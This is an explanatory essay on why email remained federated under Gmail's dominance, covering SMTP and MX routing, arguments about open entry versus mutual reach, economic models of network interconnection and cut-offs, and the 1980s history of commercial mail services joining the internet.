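# Why email stayed open under Gmail, and what that implies for open social networks

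## How email passes between providers, and the claim about Gmail

Email is a federated service, which means that many independent providers run it and users of one can write to users of any other. This works because all the servers follow the same public rules. Some companies, universities and hobbyists run mail servers for themselves, while firms such as Google, Microsoft and Yahoo run them for the public. Gmail, which Google opened in 2004, now has by far the largest share of users, but they can still exchange messages with people at small providers. Most chat services and social networks don't let their users write to people on other services.

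That history matters to anyone who builds or regulates open social networks. Mastodon runs on many independent servers, Meta's Threads connects to them in part, and Bluesky runs on a protocol that other firms may use. All of them face the question of what happens when one provider is far bigger than the rest, and email is the obvious example of a network that stayed open anyway. Whether social networks could do the same depends on why email stayed open, and the explanations are easier to judge after following one message from sender to recipient.

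### The path of one message

Suppose Alice owns the domain small.example and pays a small hosting company to handle its mail. She writes from alice@small.example to bob@gmail.com. Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2021), in *Who's Got Your Mail?*, a measurement study of mail hosting, describe the standard route, which in Alice's case goes like this:

1. Alice's mail program connects to her hosting company's server and logs in with her password. The server takes new messages only from the company's own customers, so strangers can't send through it.
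2. The server takes the part of Bob's address after the @ sign, gmail.com, and looks it up in the domain name system, the internet's public directory of names. There it finds the MX record (for "mail exchanger"), the public entry that names the server accepting mail for that domain. A domain can list several servers, each with a preference number, and the sender tries the lowest number first.
3. Alice's server connects to the Google server it found and hands over the message using SMTP, the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol, whose first version dates from 1981. Google's server sends a greeting, Alice's server gives its name, and Google's server returns a list of the optional features it supports. Alice's server then transmits the sender's address, the recipient's address and the text.
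4. Google's server replies with a numerical code. One range of codes means acceptance, another a temporary refusal (try again later), a third a permanent refusal, in which case Alice gets a failure notice. By accepting, Google takes on the duty to deliver the message or report that it could not.
5. Google's filters decide whether the message looks like spam, and Google stores it in Bob's inbox or his spam folder. Bob reads it on a web page that Google also runs.

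Only the lookup and the handover need common rules. Google and Alice's host can each redesign their users' inboxes without consulting the other. The weak spot for Alice is the end of the route, where SMTP lets the receiving provider refuse a message for its own reasons, and Google alone judges whether her message is spam.

### Who lets a provider in

Alice's hosting company needs a domain name, an internet address and software that follows SMTP to send and receive email. It rents the name and the address from companies that offer them to anyone, and good mail software is free. It doesn't apply to join email, and Google doesn't approve it in advance. Liu and colleagues note that email, unlike the postal service, has no central administration, and that the owner of each domain decides how and where to accept mail.

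The rules come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body whose working groups anyone can join. *RFC 5321* (Klensin, 2008) defines the version of SMTP that has been in use for most of Gmail's life. The IETF has since approved a revision, *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol*, and the approval notice credits the text to a working group, not to any provider. A companion document, *Applicability Statement for IETF Core Email Protocols* (Klensin and Murchison, 2026), was waiting for final editing in early November 2026. Google's engineers can argue for changes in the working groups like anyone else. On its own, Google can only set conditions for the mail its servers accept, but those conditions matter a good deal.

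The MX record is younger than SMTP. *Mail Routing and the Domain System* (Partridge, 1986) specified how to route mail by it. The closest it comes to an admission procedure is advice to check with a machine's administrator before listing the machine in an MX record, so that messages don't loop between servers. Agreement on the record was an achievement because several dissimilar mail networks existed side by side in the 1980s. Dave Crocker, who worked on the early email standards, made this point on a mailing list about internet history. John Levine replied in *Why it happened the way it did?* (2025) that SMTP mail is "still the only truly federated service we have", though Mastodon's users might dispute "only".

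The MX record gives domain owners a lot of freedom, and an email address does not reveal how they use it. Mail for netflix.com goes to Google. Mail for gsipartners.com does too, but its MX record names a machine called mailhost.gsipartners.com, and Liu and colleagues had to connect to it to discover whose it was. Their own university lists a server under ucsd.edu that belongs to Proofpoint, a company that filters mail for other organisations. Some owners route their mail through several companies in turn. *They Will See Johnny's Message* (2026), a study of encryption along email's delivery paths, infers that zoom.us sends its incoming mail through Proofpoint with Google behind it, and reports that zendesk.com lists the filtering company Mimecast ahead of Google. Other domains have Google as their main server and a Microsoft, Amazon or Zoho server as the backup.

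Alice can switch her incoming mail to a new hosting company with one edit to the MX record for small.example. Servers around the world start delivering to the new host as their stored copies of the old record expire. She keeps her address and her correspondents don't need to know, though someone has to copy her old messages across. The domain's owner controls this record. Google owns gmail.com, so Bob can't point bob@gmail.com at another provider, and the same goes for anyone whose address is at a domain their provider owns. This makes it harder for Bob to leave Gmail, but that is a separate problem from whether Alice can reach him.

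### Kumar's claim

In February 2021, Rohan Kumar, who blogs as Seirdy, summarized the usual explanation for email's openness in *Keeping platforms open*, an essay about how open platforms become closed. Kumar lists three ways this happens: a vendor forces its users onto a different system, one piece of software becomes so dominant that it replaces the standard, or dominant software accumulates features that no standard covers. The passage on Gmail concerns only the first of these.

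In Kumar's account, forced migration works when users are in a "boxed platform", where one vendor controls both the program people use and the server behind it, and users talk almost entirely to each other. The vendor can then switch both at once to a closed protocol, and hardly anyone notices a broken connection. Kumar thinks this is how several chat services abandoned a shared protocol. But if Bob and Alice use different programs and different providers, four pieces of software run by different people have to stay compatible, and a vendor that changes its own two breaks the conversation.

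Kumar argues that email is in the second situation. Gmail is dominant but "other email providers remain popular", and Gmail users need to write to people who use them, so Google can't simply move its users to a system that is incompatible with everybody else's mail. Smaller firms are under the same pressure. Proton Mail, Tutanota and Hey have some hold over their customers because they don't support the standard protocols for reading mail in a program of the customer's choice (Proton offers a bridge program as a workaround), but all three still have to support SMTP.

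The argument packs together three things that could be true or false separately.

- Diversity of providers: a large share of the people and organisations that Gmail users write to have their mail somewhere else. This is a matter of counting.
- Inertia: the existing mass of servers, programs and habits changes slowly, so nobody can replace email quickly even with a better system. Kumar only implies this, through the four pieces of software that would all have to change. Other versions of the explanation lean on it heavily.
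- The cost of a cut-off: if Google refused to exchange messages with all outside providers, Gmail's own users would lose contact with people they need, and Google would suffer for it.

The third depends on the first. With no diversity, Gmail users would lose almost nothing in a cut-off, and a cut-off may start to benefit Google even before diversity falls that far. The third also assumes, though Kumar doesn't say so, that users who lose contacts will leave Gmail or use it less. If they instead blame the other provider and persuade their friends to open Gmail accounts, the cut-off benefits Google.

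There is another gap, and it seems to me the more serious one for small providers, to put it as any of them might.

Kumar's reasoning covers a refusal of all outside mail but is of little help with targeted degradation, in which a large provider worsens its connection with one small rival and keeps its other connections. If Google stopped accepting mail from small.example, only the few Gmail users who write to Alice would be affected.

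### How large Gmail is

Kumar gave no figure for Gmail's dominance. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* (January 2026) gives a round figure of 3 billion users. On 19 May, in *I/O 2026*, Pichai (2026) said that five Google products had more than 3 billion users each, but did not name them. Neowin's *These 13 Google products now have more than 1 billion users each* (2026) lists Gmail among the five.

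In its *Email Statistics Report, 2024-2028* (December 2024), the market research firm Radicati Group forecast 4.73 billion total email users in 2026. Dividing Google's count of Gmail users by that forecast gives about 63%. This is not a market share, because many people have more than one address, and someone with a Gmail account at home and a Microsoft one at work is a Gmail user who also gets mail elsewhere. It is at best a rough estimate of the share of email users who have a Gmail account, since Google does not explain what it counts as a user.

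Even on that generous reading, some 1.7 billion people use email without Gmail, and that figure leaves out the work addresses of Gmail users. Gmail users also need mail from organisations. Radicati Group points out that people need an email address to sign up for almost anything online, and that shops rely on email for confirmations and notices. If Gmail refused outside mail, its users would stop receiving receipts and password resets from every sender on other servers. On this rough count, Kumar's premise about diversity holds.

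### The opposing claim

Others consider the network's openness a formality. Carlos Fenollosa ran a personal mail server from 1999 and gave up in September 2022. *After self-hosting my email for twenty-three years* (Fenollosa, 2022) grants that email is still an open protocol but denies that this helps: "You just cannot create another first-class node of this network." Fenollosa thinks a few big companies now decide whose mail arrives, so domain owners can still choose any host, but only the hosts those companies trust are worth choosing.

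Fenollosa's evidence is personal experience. Many servers refused mail from home internet connections, so Fenollosa moved to a rented server, but messages still went missing. Fenollosa adopted the standard measures for proving a sender's identity, enrolled in the programmes that Google and Microsoft run for senders, got a perfect score from a testing site and had used the same internet address for ten years without sending spam. Fenollosa argues that large providers block whole ranges of addresses because filtering every message costs too much, and that they delete some mail without telling the sender or the recipient.

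This rules out bad server configuration as the explanation, but it is much weaker evidence about motive. Fenollosa accuses the big companies of deliberately hampering small servers, then partly retracts this in a footnote, calling it an exaggerated conspiracy theory. One case also does not show how common the problem is. Downes, who writes about online learning, reports the same experience and now routes personal mail through Gmail, but people whose servers work have less reason to write about them.

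Kumar agrees with much of this. In the same essay that explains why Google can't close email, Kumar describes an "email oligopoly" and says Gmail's spam filters are biased against small providers. Kumar also quotes Migadu, a small mail host, complaining that some servers rejected correct messages only because Migadu sent so few.

### Two meanings of "survived"

Kumar can hold both views because "email stayed open" has two meanings. It can mean mutual reach, where users of different providers can still write to each other, or open entry, where a newcomer can still set up a server whose mail other providers accept.

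Fenollosa's last step shows how different mutual reach and open entry are. Fenollosa changed the MX record of a personal domain to point to a large provider, the same single edit that protects Alice from her hosting company. Fenollosa was no longer an operator, but kept the old address and could expect messages to arrive again. If every small operator did the same and a dozen firms carried all the world's mail, open entry would be gone, but anyone with an address could still write to anyone else. It is hard to imagine open entry without mutual reach, since a newcomer whose mail the others accept has reach by definition.

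The three parts of Kumar's argument mostly support mutual reach, meaning that existing providers can exchange mail with each other. Google has to keep exchanging mail with Microsoft's customers, and inertia keeps both large and small providers using SMTP. Neither fact gives Google much reason to accept mail from a new server. The daily traffic between large providers is the best evidence that mutual reach survived, but it doesn't show whether a new server can get its mail accepted.

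The trend in hosting also doesn't show whether newcomers can get their messages through. Liu and colleagues found a handful of companies gaining domains while fewer organisations ran their own mail. That could happen because newcomers' messages were being blocked, or because running a server was possible but a nuisance. Telling these explanations apart takes delivery tests, in which someone sends mail from a small server and checks where it lands.

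## Economic models of when a large network gains by cutting others off

Kumar's argument holds only if Google would lose by refusing outside mail, but a large network doesn't always lose by closing itself off. Economists have modeled when it loses and when it gains, and most of their models go back to a dispute over the internet's long-distance cables.

In 1998 two American telephone companies, WorldCom and MCI, planned to merge. Each owned one of the four largest internet backbones, the long-haul networks that carry traffic between smaller internet providers. Backbones pass traffic to each other under private agreements, much as mail providers accept each other's messages. Competition authorities in Washington and Brussels feared that the merged firm would let its links to other networks deteriorate, and they made the companies sell about half of their internet assets before merging.

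Crémer, Rey and Tirole (1999) turned that fear into a model in *Connectivity in the Commercial Internet*, which the *Journal of Industrial Economics* published the following year (Crémer, Rey and Tirole 2000). The three economists had advised GTE, which owned a competing backbone, and they drew on that work with GTE's permission, though they state that the views are their own. That interest could more easily have affected their assumptions than their algebra, which anyone can check. Other economists have since changed several of the assumptions.

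### The model with two networks

Two networks compete for customers. Each has an installed base, meaning the customers it already has, as opposed to those it still competes for. The model uses these symbols:

- β₁ and β₂ are the installed bases of networks 1 and 2, and network 1 is the larger. These customers have signed contracts, so they can't leave and their payments don't change.
- q₁ and q₂ are the numbers of new customers each network signs up. All the new customers up for grabs add up to 1.
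- θ is the quality of the link between the networks, from 0 (no link) to 1 (as good as being on the same network).
- v is how much customers care about reaching other people. It has to stay below 0.5, because stronger network effects would tip the whole market to one firm.
- s₁ is the quality that customers of network 1 experience.

The quality of network 1 is then

s₁ = v[(β₁ + q₁) + θ(β₂ + q₂)]

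and the formula for network 2 swaps the numbers. A customer of network 1 counts everyone on that network in full and everyone on the other at the discount θ.

The value new customers place on a bare connection is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each customer adds a network's quality s to that value, subtracts its price, and joins the network with the higher total, or neither if both totals are negative. Serving a new customer costs the network c.

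The firms move in two stages. First, each firm chooses the quality of its side of the link. The link is only as good as its worse side, so either firm can cut it alone, but keeping it open takes both. Then each firm chooses how many new customers to serve, and prices adjust until that many sign up.

A poorer link between two networks makes both less useful, so fewer people join either. Crémer and colleagues call this the demand expansion effect, because a better link would draw more people in. But the smaller network loses more, because most of the people its customers want to reach are on the larger one. Newcomers who would have been indifferent now lean towards the larger network, which is the quality differentiation effect. The larger firm gains from a cut-off when this advantage outweighs the customers it loses as the whole market shrinks.

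Solving both firms' choices together gives the number of new customers that network 1 signs up:

q₁ = ½ × [ (2(1 − c) + v(1 + θ)β) / (2(1 − v) + (1 − θv)) + (1 − θ)vΔ / (2(1 − v) − (1 − θv)) ]

Here β is the total installed base and Δ is the larger base minus the smaller one. For network 2, the second fraction has a minus sign. Each firm's profit on new customers is (1 − v)q².

### A worked example

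Take v = 0.25, c = 0.3 and β = 1, so there are as many existing customers as potential new ones.

1. With full connection (θ = 1) the second fraction is zero. The first is (1.4 + 0.5) / (1.5 + 0.75) = 0.844, and half of that is 0.422. Each network signs up 0.422 new customers, whatever its installed base.
2. Each firm's profit is 0.75 × 0.422² = 0.134.
3. After a cut-off (θ = 0) the first fraction falls to (1.4 + 0.25) / (1.5 + 1) = 0.66. The second becomes 0.25Δ / 0.5, or 0.5Δ. The larger network signs up 0.33 + 0.25Δ and the smaller 0.33 − 0.25Δ.
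4. If the larger network has 60% of the installed base, Δ is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. It signs up 0.38 new customers and makes 0.108, which is less than 0.134, so the cut-off costs it money.
5. If it has 80%, Δ is 0.6. It signs up 0.48 and makes 0.173, so the cut-off pays.
6. It breaks even when 0.33 + 0.25Δ = 0.422. That gives Δ = 0.369, or a share of about 68%.

| Link | Larger network's share of installed base | New customers, larger / smaller | Profit, larger / smaller |
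|---|---|---|---|
| Full connection | any | 0.422 / 0.422 | 0.134 / 0.134 |
| Cut-off | 60% | 0.38 / 0.28 | 0.108 / 0.059 |
| Cut-off | 68% | 0.42 / 0.24 | 0.134 / 0.042 |
| Cut-off | 80% | 0.48 / 0.18 | 0.173 / 0.024 |

The cut-off reduces the total number of new customers from 0.844 to 0.66 in every case. The smaller network always wants the best possible link. If the link costs nothing to maintain, the larger network wants either a perfect link or none.

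The 68% break-even share depends on invented numbers and is not a forecast. It rises to 73% if people care less about reaching each other (v = 0.1) and falls to 66% if they care more (v = 0.3). So we can't tell from the rough figure of 63% for email users with a Gmail account whether Google is above or below the break-even share.

### Who pays for the cut-off

At an 80% share, the cut-off takes away about 31% of what connections are worth to the larger network's existing customers. The firm loses no revenue from them, because their contracts fix what they pay. The result depends heavily on this assumption. Kumar assumes the opposite, that Gmail's users would punish Google for the contacts they lost.

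Foros, Kind and Sand (2004), in *Do Internet Incumbents Choose Low Interconnection Quality?*, dropped it. (Their funding came from Telenor, Norway's dominant telephone company, so interests ran in both directions in this literature.) In their version a network earns an amount w from each existing customer for every person that customer can reach, so a poorer link cuts into the firm's own income. Suppose the 80% network earns four-fifths of what reach is worth to its existing customers, which means w = 0.2 against v = 0.25. A cut-off still wins it more new customers, 0.64 instead of 0.55. But its total profit is 0.435 with the cut-off and 0.446 with the full link, so it keeps the link. The balance tips at a w of roughly three-fifths of v. (These totals follow from their definitions of price and profit. The condensed profit formula they print later counts part of the income from existing customers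 twice.)

So a firm with 80% of the market may gain or lose by cutting others off, depending on whether its income from existing users varies with whom they can reach.

### Several rivals

Email has thousands of providers, and if Google refused all their mail they would still accept each other's. Crémer and colleagues looked at a small case of this. With four equal networks, they found that none gains by worsening a link to another, because it would lose ground to the two that stayed fully connected. If two of the four merge, the merged network has half the installed base and its two rivals have a quarter each. It still doesn't gain by cutting off both rivals. In the worked example, doing so reduces its new customers from 0.317 to 0.15, while each rival signs up 0.30.

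The rivals do so well because they share one pool of reachable people, as large as the big network's own, and still compete with each other to add to it. Malueg and Schwartz (2006) centre their analysis on this in *Compatibility Incentives of a Large Network Facing Multiple Rivals*. Customers expect the linked rivals to add people more aggressively than one firm would and choose accordingly, so a cut-off can tip the market away from the largest firm, whatever its share. In a 2003 working-paper version, *Interconnection Incentives of a Large Network Facing Multiple Rivals*, they state that a share above one half is "necessary but not sufficient" for degradation to be profitable. In a 2001 draft, *Interconnection Incentives of a Large Network*, they found that, with plausible values for the internet of the time, degradation was unlikely to be profitable unless the largest network had significantly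 more than half of the installed base.

The worked example behaves the same way. Against one rival the larger network breaks even at 68%, but against two equal rivals that stay linked it needs about 72%. Malueg and Schwartz found that adding more rivals doesn't always raise the threshold, so this pattern may not hold for thousands of providers. They also found that a cut-off becomes more attractive when few customers remain to be won, which is less reassuring for email because most people online already have it.

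Still, these results support Kumar's view of a total refusal. If Google stopped accepting any outside mail, it would compete with every other provider at once, and they would still exchange mail with each other.

### Targeted degradation

The results on targeted degradation in the same paper by Crémer and colleagues are much less reassuring. If the merged network, again with half the installed base, cuts off one of its two rivals, its customers can still reach three-quarters of all existing customers. The spared rival's customers can reach all of them, because it is still connected to both other networks. The target's customers can reach only half, and the target may sign up no new customers.

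This works only if the spared rival doesn't pass the target's traffic on to the large network. Crémer and colleagues argue that it won't. The large network can keep the remaining link just wide enough for the spared rival's own traffic, so that adding the target's would clog it. The spared rival also benefits from being the only network with full reach. It might fear being cut off next, but by then it is somewhat closer to the large network in size, and in their calculation the large network no longer gains by cutting it off.

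The proof covers the case where the target wins no new customers, and it requires fairly strong network effects (v above one third). With v = 0.4, c = 0.6 and a total installed base of 0.8, each of the three networks signs up 0.300 new customers when all links are good. When the large network cuts off one rival, it signs up 0.311, the spared rival 0.444 and the target none. The large network's profit rises by about 8%, from 0.054 to 0.058, but most of the benefit goes to the spared rival.

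With the weaker network effects of the first worked example, a network with half the market would lose by cutting off one rival, since its new customers would drop from 0.317 to 0.280. It would begin to gain at a share of about 61%, compared with 72% for leaving the system by cutting off both rivals. For Alice's hosting company, this difference is the economic version of the weakness in Kumar's argument.

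### Public rules and easy entry

Nicholas Economides, an economist at New York University, thinks both kinds of degradation would backfire. In *The Economics of the Internet* (2007), he gives three conditions under which a network can use its size to create a bottleneck: it runs on proprietary standards, no customer needs to reach people on more than one network, and customers can't easily change provider. AT&T came close to meeting them in the early twentieth century, when it refused to connect independent telephone companies. It controlled the technical standards and the only long-distance service in most of the United States, and customers who wanted both networks had to pay heavily. AT&T eventually bought most of the independents.

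Economides argues that none of this held for the backbones, because the internet's protocols are public, users expect to reach everyone, and the internet providers who buy backbone service can switch suppliers or use two at once. Targeted degradation fails for the same reasons. The target's customers would move to a third network with full reach, not to the attacker, whose reach would have shrunk. The attacker's customers would also start to leave, and if the target went out of business, a new firm could take its place. Economides also asks why nobody had seen a backbone do this to a rival.

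The point about where customers go is the strongest, and the model's results partly support it, since the spared rival gains far more than the attacker. The lack of cases is weaker evidence, because regulators had just forced the one merger that worried them to shed half its internet assets, so nobody saw what the full-sized firm would have done. The later history of backbones fits the argument about entry. Besen and Israel (2013), two economists at consulting firms, describe a change from a hierarchy with a few top-level networks to a "mesh" in which many more participants exchange traffic directly.

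Email fails Economides's first two conditions for a bottleneck as clearly as the backbones did, because SMTP is public and Gmail's users need mail from shops, banks and employers that use other providers. It is less clear that email fails the third, because Bob can't take his gmail.com address with him if he switches providers. He would have to give his bank, doctor and relatives a new address on his own, whereas backbone customers were companies with engineers and contracts.

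### Newer models of platforms

In recent theory, the large firm often has less to lose from openness than the backbone model suggests. In *Platform Competition and Interoperability*, Ekmekci, White and Wu (2024) study platforms that charge users a fee to join and then collect more from them later, as makers of game consoles do. Each user can join only one platform. When network effects are strong, one of two identical platforms can become dominant because users gain more from joining the platform that others use. At the strongest effects for which they guarantee a stable outcome, their formulas give the leader about 69% of users. If users of one platform get just a ninth of the usual benefit from people on the other, the lopsided outcome disappears and the two split the market evenly.

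A small degree of interoperability hurts the leader, but under the same formulas full interoperability raises its profit from 0.60 to 1.00, even though it loses its lead. When network effects belong to one platform, each firm cuts prices hard to win users, and that pressure goes away when both platforms share them.

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result for any number of equal-sized platforms in *A network approach to interoperability*. They find that connecting all the platforms maximizes both total welfare and industry profit. *From Centrality Discounts to Centrality Premia* (2026) finds the same softening of price competition in social networks, with higher prices and profits when all users have the same number of contacts. In these models, firms would often choose to connect without a regulator requiring it.

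In Huang and colleagues' model, when network effects are strong, users can be better off if platforms form separate clubs, each open only to its members. One member's price cut makes the whole club more attractive and can even bring its partners customers, so prices fall by more than the lost reach is worth to users. This result doesn't justify a few big mail providers shutting out the rest, because the model's clubs are all the same size and every platform belongs to one.

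### Where email departs from the models

Every model above assumes that firms charge prices, but an ordinary Gmail account is free. In the newer models, one of the main reasons a large firm welcomes interoperability is that it softens price competition, which doesn't apply to free accounts. Economides argues that a backbone with market power would sooner raise its price than degrade all its links, because only the price rise brings in money directly. This argument is weaker for a provider whose product is free, which may find it easier to impose a worse connection than a charge.

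Google earns its money from advertising and from selling organisations office software that includes mail. Both businesses make Gmail look more like the network in Foros and colleagues' model than the original backbone. A company that pays for Google's office package wants mail from customers and suppliers, whichever provider they use, and would have little use for an address that only Gmail users could write to. Advertising depends on people coming back, and they would have fewer reasons to open an inbox that no longer received receipts and password resets. In that model, w is well above zero, and a total cut-off looks like a bad idea even at a very large share.

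People can also hold several email accounts. Crémer and colleagues found that a larger network has more reason to degrade its connection to a rival when some customers already belong to both, because those customers can still reach everybody and the cut-off does less harm. If many of Alice's customers also have Gmail accounts, Google loses less by dropping her host. In the model, the large network prefers to target the rival whose customers overlap most with its own.

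New customers could respond to a cut-off by joining both networks, which would undo its effect. Crémer and colleagues show that this needn't happen, but their condition depends on each extra connection being costly. If that cost, c, is zero in the worked example with an 80% share, the condition fails, because the smaller network would earn 0.27 by selling a connection to everyone who lacked one and only 0.07 by staying small. Since a second mailbox is free, though inconvenient, a cut-off would probably leave many people with two. The same paper suggests that customers of the small network would open an account on the large one before the reverse happened, which favours Google.

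Small email providers also differ from those in the model, where installed bases stop mattering once the link is perfect. A firm with a handful of customers then signs up as many new ones as the market leader, so the leader gains something by getting rid of it. Alice's hosting company seems very unlikely to take many users from Google even if all its mail arrived, so Google has little to gain from hurting it on purpose.

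Google may not need a motive to worsen its connection with other providers, though. A mail provider can do so in one direction only, by refusing or misfiling incoming mail while its own users' messages still go out. Spam filtering can have this effect whether or not anyone intends it. Bob may never learn that a message from Alice went missing, and if he does, he can't tell whose fault it was, so he can't punish the provider responsible. Crémer and colleagues noticed the same problem with internet backbones, whose customers often couldn't tell which network was causing a delay. When a link costs money to maintain, even a firm with nothing against its rivals will generally want one that is less than perfect. Google has to pay to sort mail from every small server, even if few of its users are expecting any.

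## What happened when mail networks joined, and when providers restricted outside mail

In the 1980s, most commercial mail services in the United States carried messages only between their own subscribers. By the mid-1990s, most of them had joined one network. We can test the economic models against this history, although even the largest service had fewer than 200,000 mailboxes.

### Separate systems

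Bairstow (1987), in *E-Mail Services Broaden Links to Corporate, Telex Networks*, put the number of email users in North America at five million, citing the industry's trade association. Almost four million of them used in-house company systems, mostly on IBM and Digital Equipment computers. Even within one company, these systems didn't always connect. The Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Mail Doesn't Get Stamp of Approval* (1989) reported that Quaker Oats wasn't sure how many mail systems it had, perhaps two dozen. Most of them linked people in the same division, but not necessarily workers down the hall.

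The other million or so subscribed to public services, of which North America had at least a dozen. The largest, Western Union's EasyLink, had just over 150,000 mailboxes, and the smallest had fewer than 20,000. MCI Mail belonged to MCI, the telephone company whose merger with WorldCom later prompted the backbone model. *Selling E-Mail to America* (Schwantes, 2014), a history of MCI Mail, gives its opening prices in 1983 as $18 a year plus a dollar for each message of up to 7,500 characters, when a stamp cost 20 cents.

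After a year MCI Mail had about 100,000 subscribers, but partner companies had enrolled 65% of them automatically, and only about 12,000 people used the service regularly. One technology writer complained that a letter had sat unnoticed in his MCI inbox for three weeks. MCI responded by offering to telephone customers when they had mail.

Universities and laboratories had networks of their own. The ARPANET, which the US Defense Department paid for, grew into the internet. BITNET and CSNET connected universities that were not on it, and UUCP was a loose network of computers running the Unix operating system, which phoned each other to pass messages along. Each system wrote addresses in its own way:

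| System | Form of address |
|---|---|
| ARPANET, later the internet | user@host |
| UUCP | unc!research!ucbvax!mark |
| Telemail (commercial) | [CWARD/USCISI]TELEMAIL/USA |
| Dialcom (commercial) | 134:ABC1234 |
| MCI Mail (commercial) | several lines, like the address on an envelope |

The UUCP address lists the machines that relay the message, from unc to research to ucbvax, where Mark has an account. Horton recalls in *internet history* that people had to keep a map of the network in their heads to send mail. In 1984 he organised volunteers who each kept part of a shared map up to date, so that software could work out the routes.

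### Why the commercial services stayed apart

In October 1987, the only direct link between public mail services in the United States was the one MCI Mail and CompuServe had agreed on the year before. Joseph Norton, a Western Union vice president, told Bairstow that services avoided connecting to each other for competitive reasons. He saw no technical obstacle but "many administrative problems, such as billing". If an MCI subscriber wrote to an EasyLink subscriber, MCI would collect the one-dollar fee and EasyLink would have to store and deliver the message, so the two companies would need a contract about money. But MCI and CompuServe had written one, and MCI's customers paid the same to reach a CompuServe mailbox as another MCI mailbox.

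The backbone model assumes that a link costs nothing and that customers care a good deal about reaching people on other networks, and neither was true in 1987. Under those assumptions, networks want the best possible link unless one is much larger than the others. EasyLink had only about 15% of public mailboxes, so the model predicts the opposite of what happened. CompuServe's product manager said the MCI link worked well but that customers hadn't asked for any others, which makes sense if most subscribers hardly used the service they had. That link also joined two firms that weren't close competitors, since CompuServe sold mainly to consumers and MCI mainly to businesses.

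People who did want to reach other services found workarounds. Delphi, a small online service, kept a CompuServe account through which its users could send mail to CompuServe subscribers, but it offered CompuServe subscribers no way to write to Delphi users because billing would have been too difficult. A Californian firm ran DASnet, which held accounts on 18 mail systems, regularly collected the messages from each mailbox and re-sent them on the right system. Many services also gave each subscriber a number on telex, the older worldwide network of teleprinters. A subscriber to one mail service could write to a subscriber of another by telex, at a higher price and only if the sender knew the number. Telex connected services that had no agreement with each other, as the internet later did faster and at a lower price.

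### How a relay worked

The most ambitious workaround came from the Information Sciences Institute (ISI) at the University of Southern California. In 1981 its staff began forwarding chip designs between the ARPANET and Telemail, a commercial service, and by 1983 they were forwarding mail to and from Telemail, MCI Mail and Dialcom. *Intermail and Commercial Mail Relay services* (Westine, DeSchon and colleagues, 1990) describes the system, through which an oceanographer on Telemail, for example, could write to a colleague at a university on the internet.

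1. The oceanographer sent the message to INTERMAIL, an ordinary Telemail account that ISI held. Telemail's own software couldn't handle an internet address, so the colleague's address went into a few lines at the top of the message text.
2. A program at ISI logged in to Telemail as if it were a person, read whatever was in the mailbox and saved it to a file.
3. A second program picked out the sender, the subject and the forwarding lines, and sent the message on over the internet.
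4. To write back, the colleague could use the address [CWARD/USCISI]TELEMAIL/USA%TELEMAIL@INTERMAIL.ISI.EDU (with the oceanographer's details in place of CWARD's). The internet delivered this to ISI's computer, which used the part before the percent sign as a Telemail address.

It worked, but not smoothly. Many internet mail programs refused addresses with square brackets, and many IBM machines on BITNET couldn't print the brackets. The colon in Dialcom addresses had a special meaning in internet addresses, so some computers rejected any message that contained one. The login program depended on recognising particular words on the screen, so a minor change to a commercial service's software could disrupt some users for days. The commercial services' customer support was not much help because few staff understood why one machine would exchange mail with another.

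ISI's relay let scientists exchange mail without requiring the commercial services to adopt SMTP. But it was a government-funded research project and would have been a poor way to connect millions of people.

### The aerospace firms' ultimatum

In 1988 the Aerospace Industries Association, whose members build aircraft and weapons, told the mail services to connect to each other by March 1989 or lose its members' business. According to Schwantes, this pressure made MCI and other providers adopt X.400, a standard for exchanging messages between different mail systems. An international body of telephone authorities had approved X.400 in 1984, and European telephone monopolies had a strong incentive to cooperate on it, but American services had been slow to adopt it. In 1987 Norton expected X.400 to simplify connections with companies' in-house systems but said there was no demand for connecting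 the public ones.

After the ultimatum, pressure from users led the five big services (EasyLink, Telenet, Dialcom, MCI Mail and AT&T Mail) to agree to exchange mail by X.400, according to a *Business Week* report summarised in May 1989 in *commercial e-mail* (Jensen, 1989). Between them they had about 700,000 mailboxes. MCI eventually linked its service to 13 other networks.

Kumar's argument depends on customers who will punish a provider for cutting them off from people on other services, and these customers threatened to do so. They had unusual bargaining power because they were large companies, acted through an association, and paid for their mail and could take their business elsewhere. Someone with a free account has much less. Connecting the services also took longer than the announcements suggest. In August 1991 Martin Schoffstall of the internet provider PSI wrote in *Re: Forwarded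 from PACS-L Digest* (1991) that the aerospace association had spent years pushing the services to connect. He still treated it as an open question when X.400 would work across all of them.

### The agreement on MX records

The research networks agreed sooner. In January 1986 representatives of the internet, BITNET, CSNET and UUCP met for two days at SRI, a research institute in California, to settle the top-level domain names (such as .net) and decide how far their mail systems could work together. Craig Partridge, who wrote the specification for routing by MX record, described the meeting in *Converging on MX use* (2025). UUCP's representatives were eager to stop writing out routes. CSNET had already committed to domain names, and BITNET's representatives were interested but unsure how to adopt them. They all agreed to make domain names work, and a month later Horton published a first sketch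 for UUCP.

The MX record was useful to sites outside the internet because it can name a machine that belongs to someone else. For example, a college whose only connection was a telephone line to CSNET could register college.edu and list a CSNET relay as the server that accepted its mail. Anyone on the internet could then write to user@college.edu, and the relay held the message until it could pass it to the college over the phone line. The sender didn't need to know that the college wasn't on the internet. Partridge, who worked for CSNET at the time, made sure that the record would support this kind of relaying after discovering that the record types it replaced handled relayed mail badly.

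Alice can change hosting companies because of the same separation of address and machine, which the engineers made so that mail could reach places the internet didn't.

Before the change, it took a lot of effort for gateways between networks to construct return addresses that recipients could reply to. Partridge (2026) says in *Internet mail in the 80's* that by about 1987 the UUCP and internet gateways had effectively become the same thing.

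While a dozen commercial services had one link between them, four research networks with different software and address formats were merging their mail. The research networks had technical problems that the companies' managers said their own services didn't have. But the networks weren't competing for subscribers, and they didn't have to divide a charge of a dollar per message. Email's openness owes a good deal to having been settled by organisations with nothing to gain from keeping out each other's users.

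### Joining the hub

Vinton Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols in the 1970s, later led the building of MCI Mail. In *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic* (2015), he recalled asking in 1988 for permission to link MCI Mail to the internet. The Federal Networking Council, a body of US government agencies, agreed, and the link opened in 1989. CompuServe, Telemail and OnTyme (another commercial service) followed. Nextgov/FCW's *Remembering MCI Mail* (2007) dates MCI's connection to July 1989. CompuServe's opened the same month through a gateway at Ohio State University. ISI had already been forwarding MCI's mail for years, but with an official gateway and its own domain, mcimail.com, MCI no longer had to depend on a research project.

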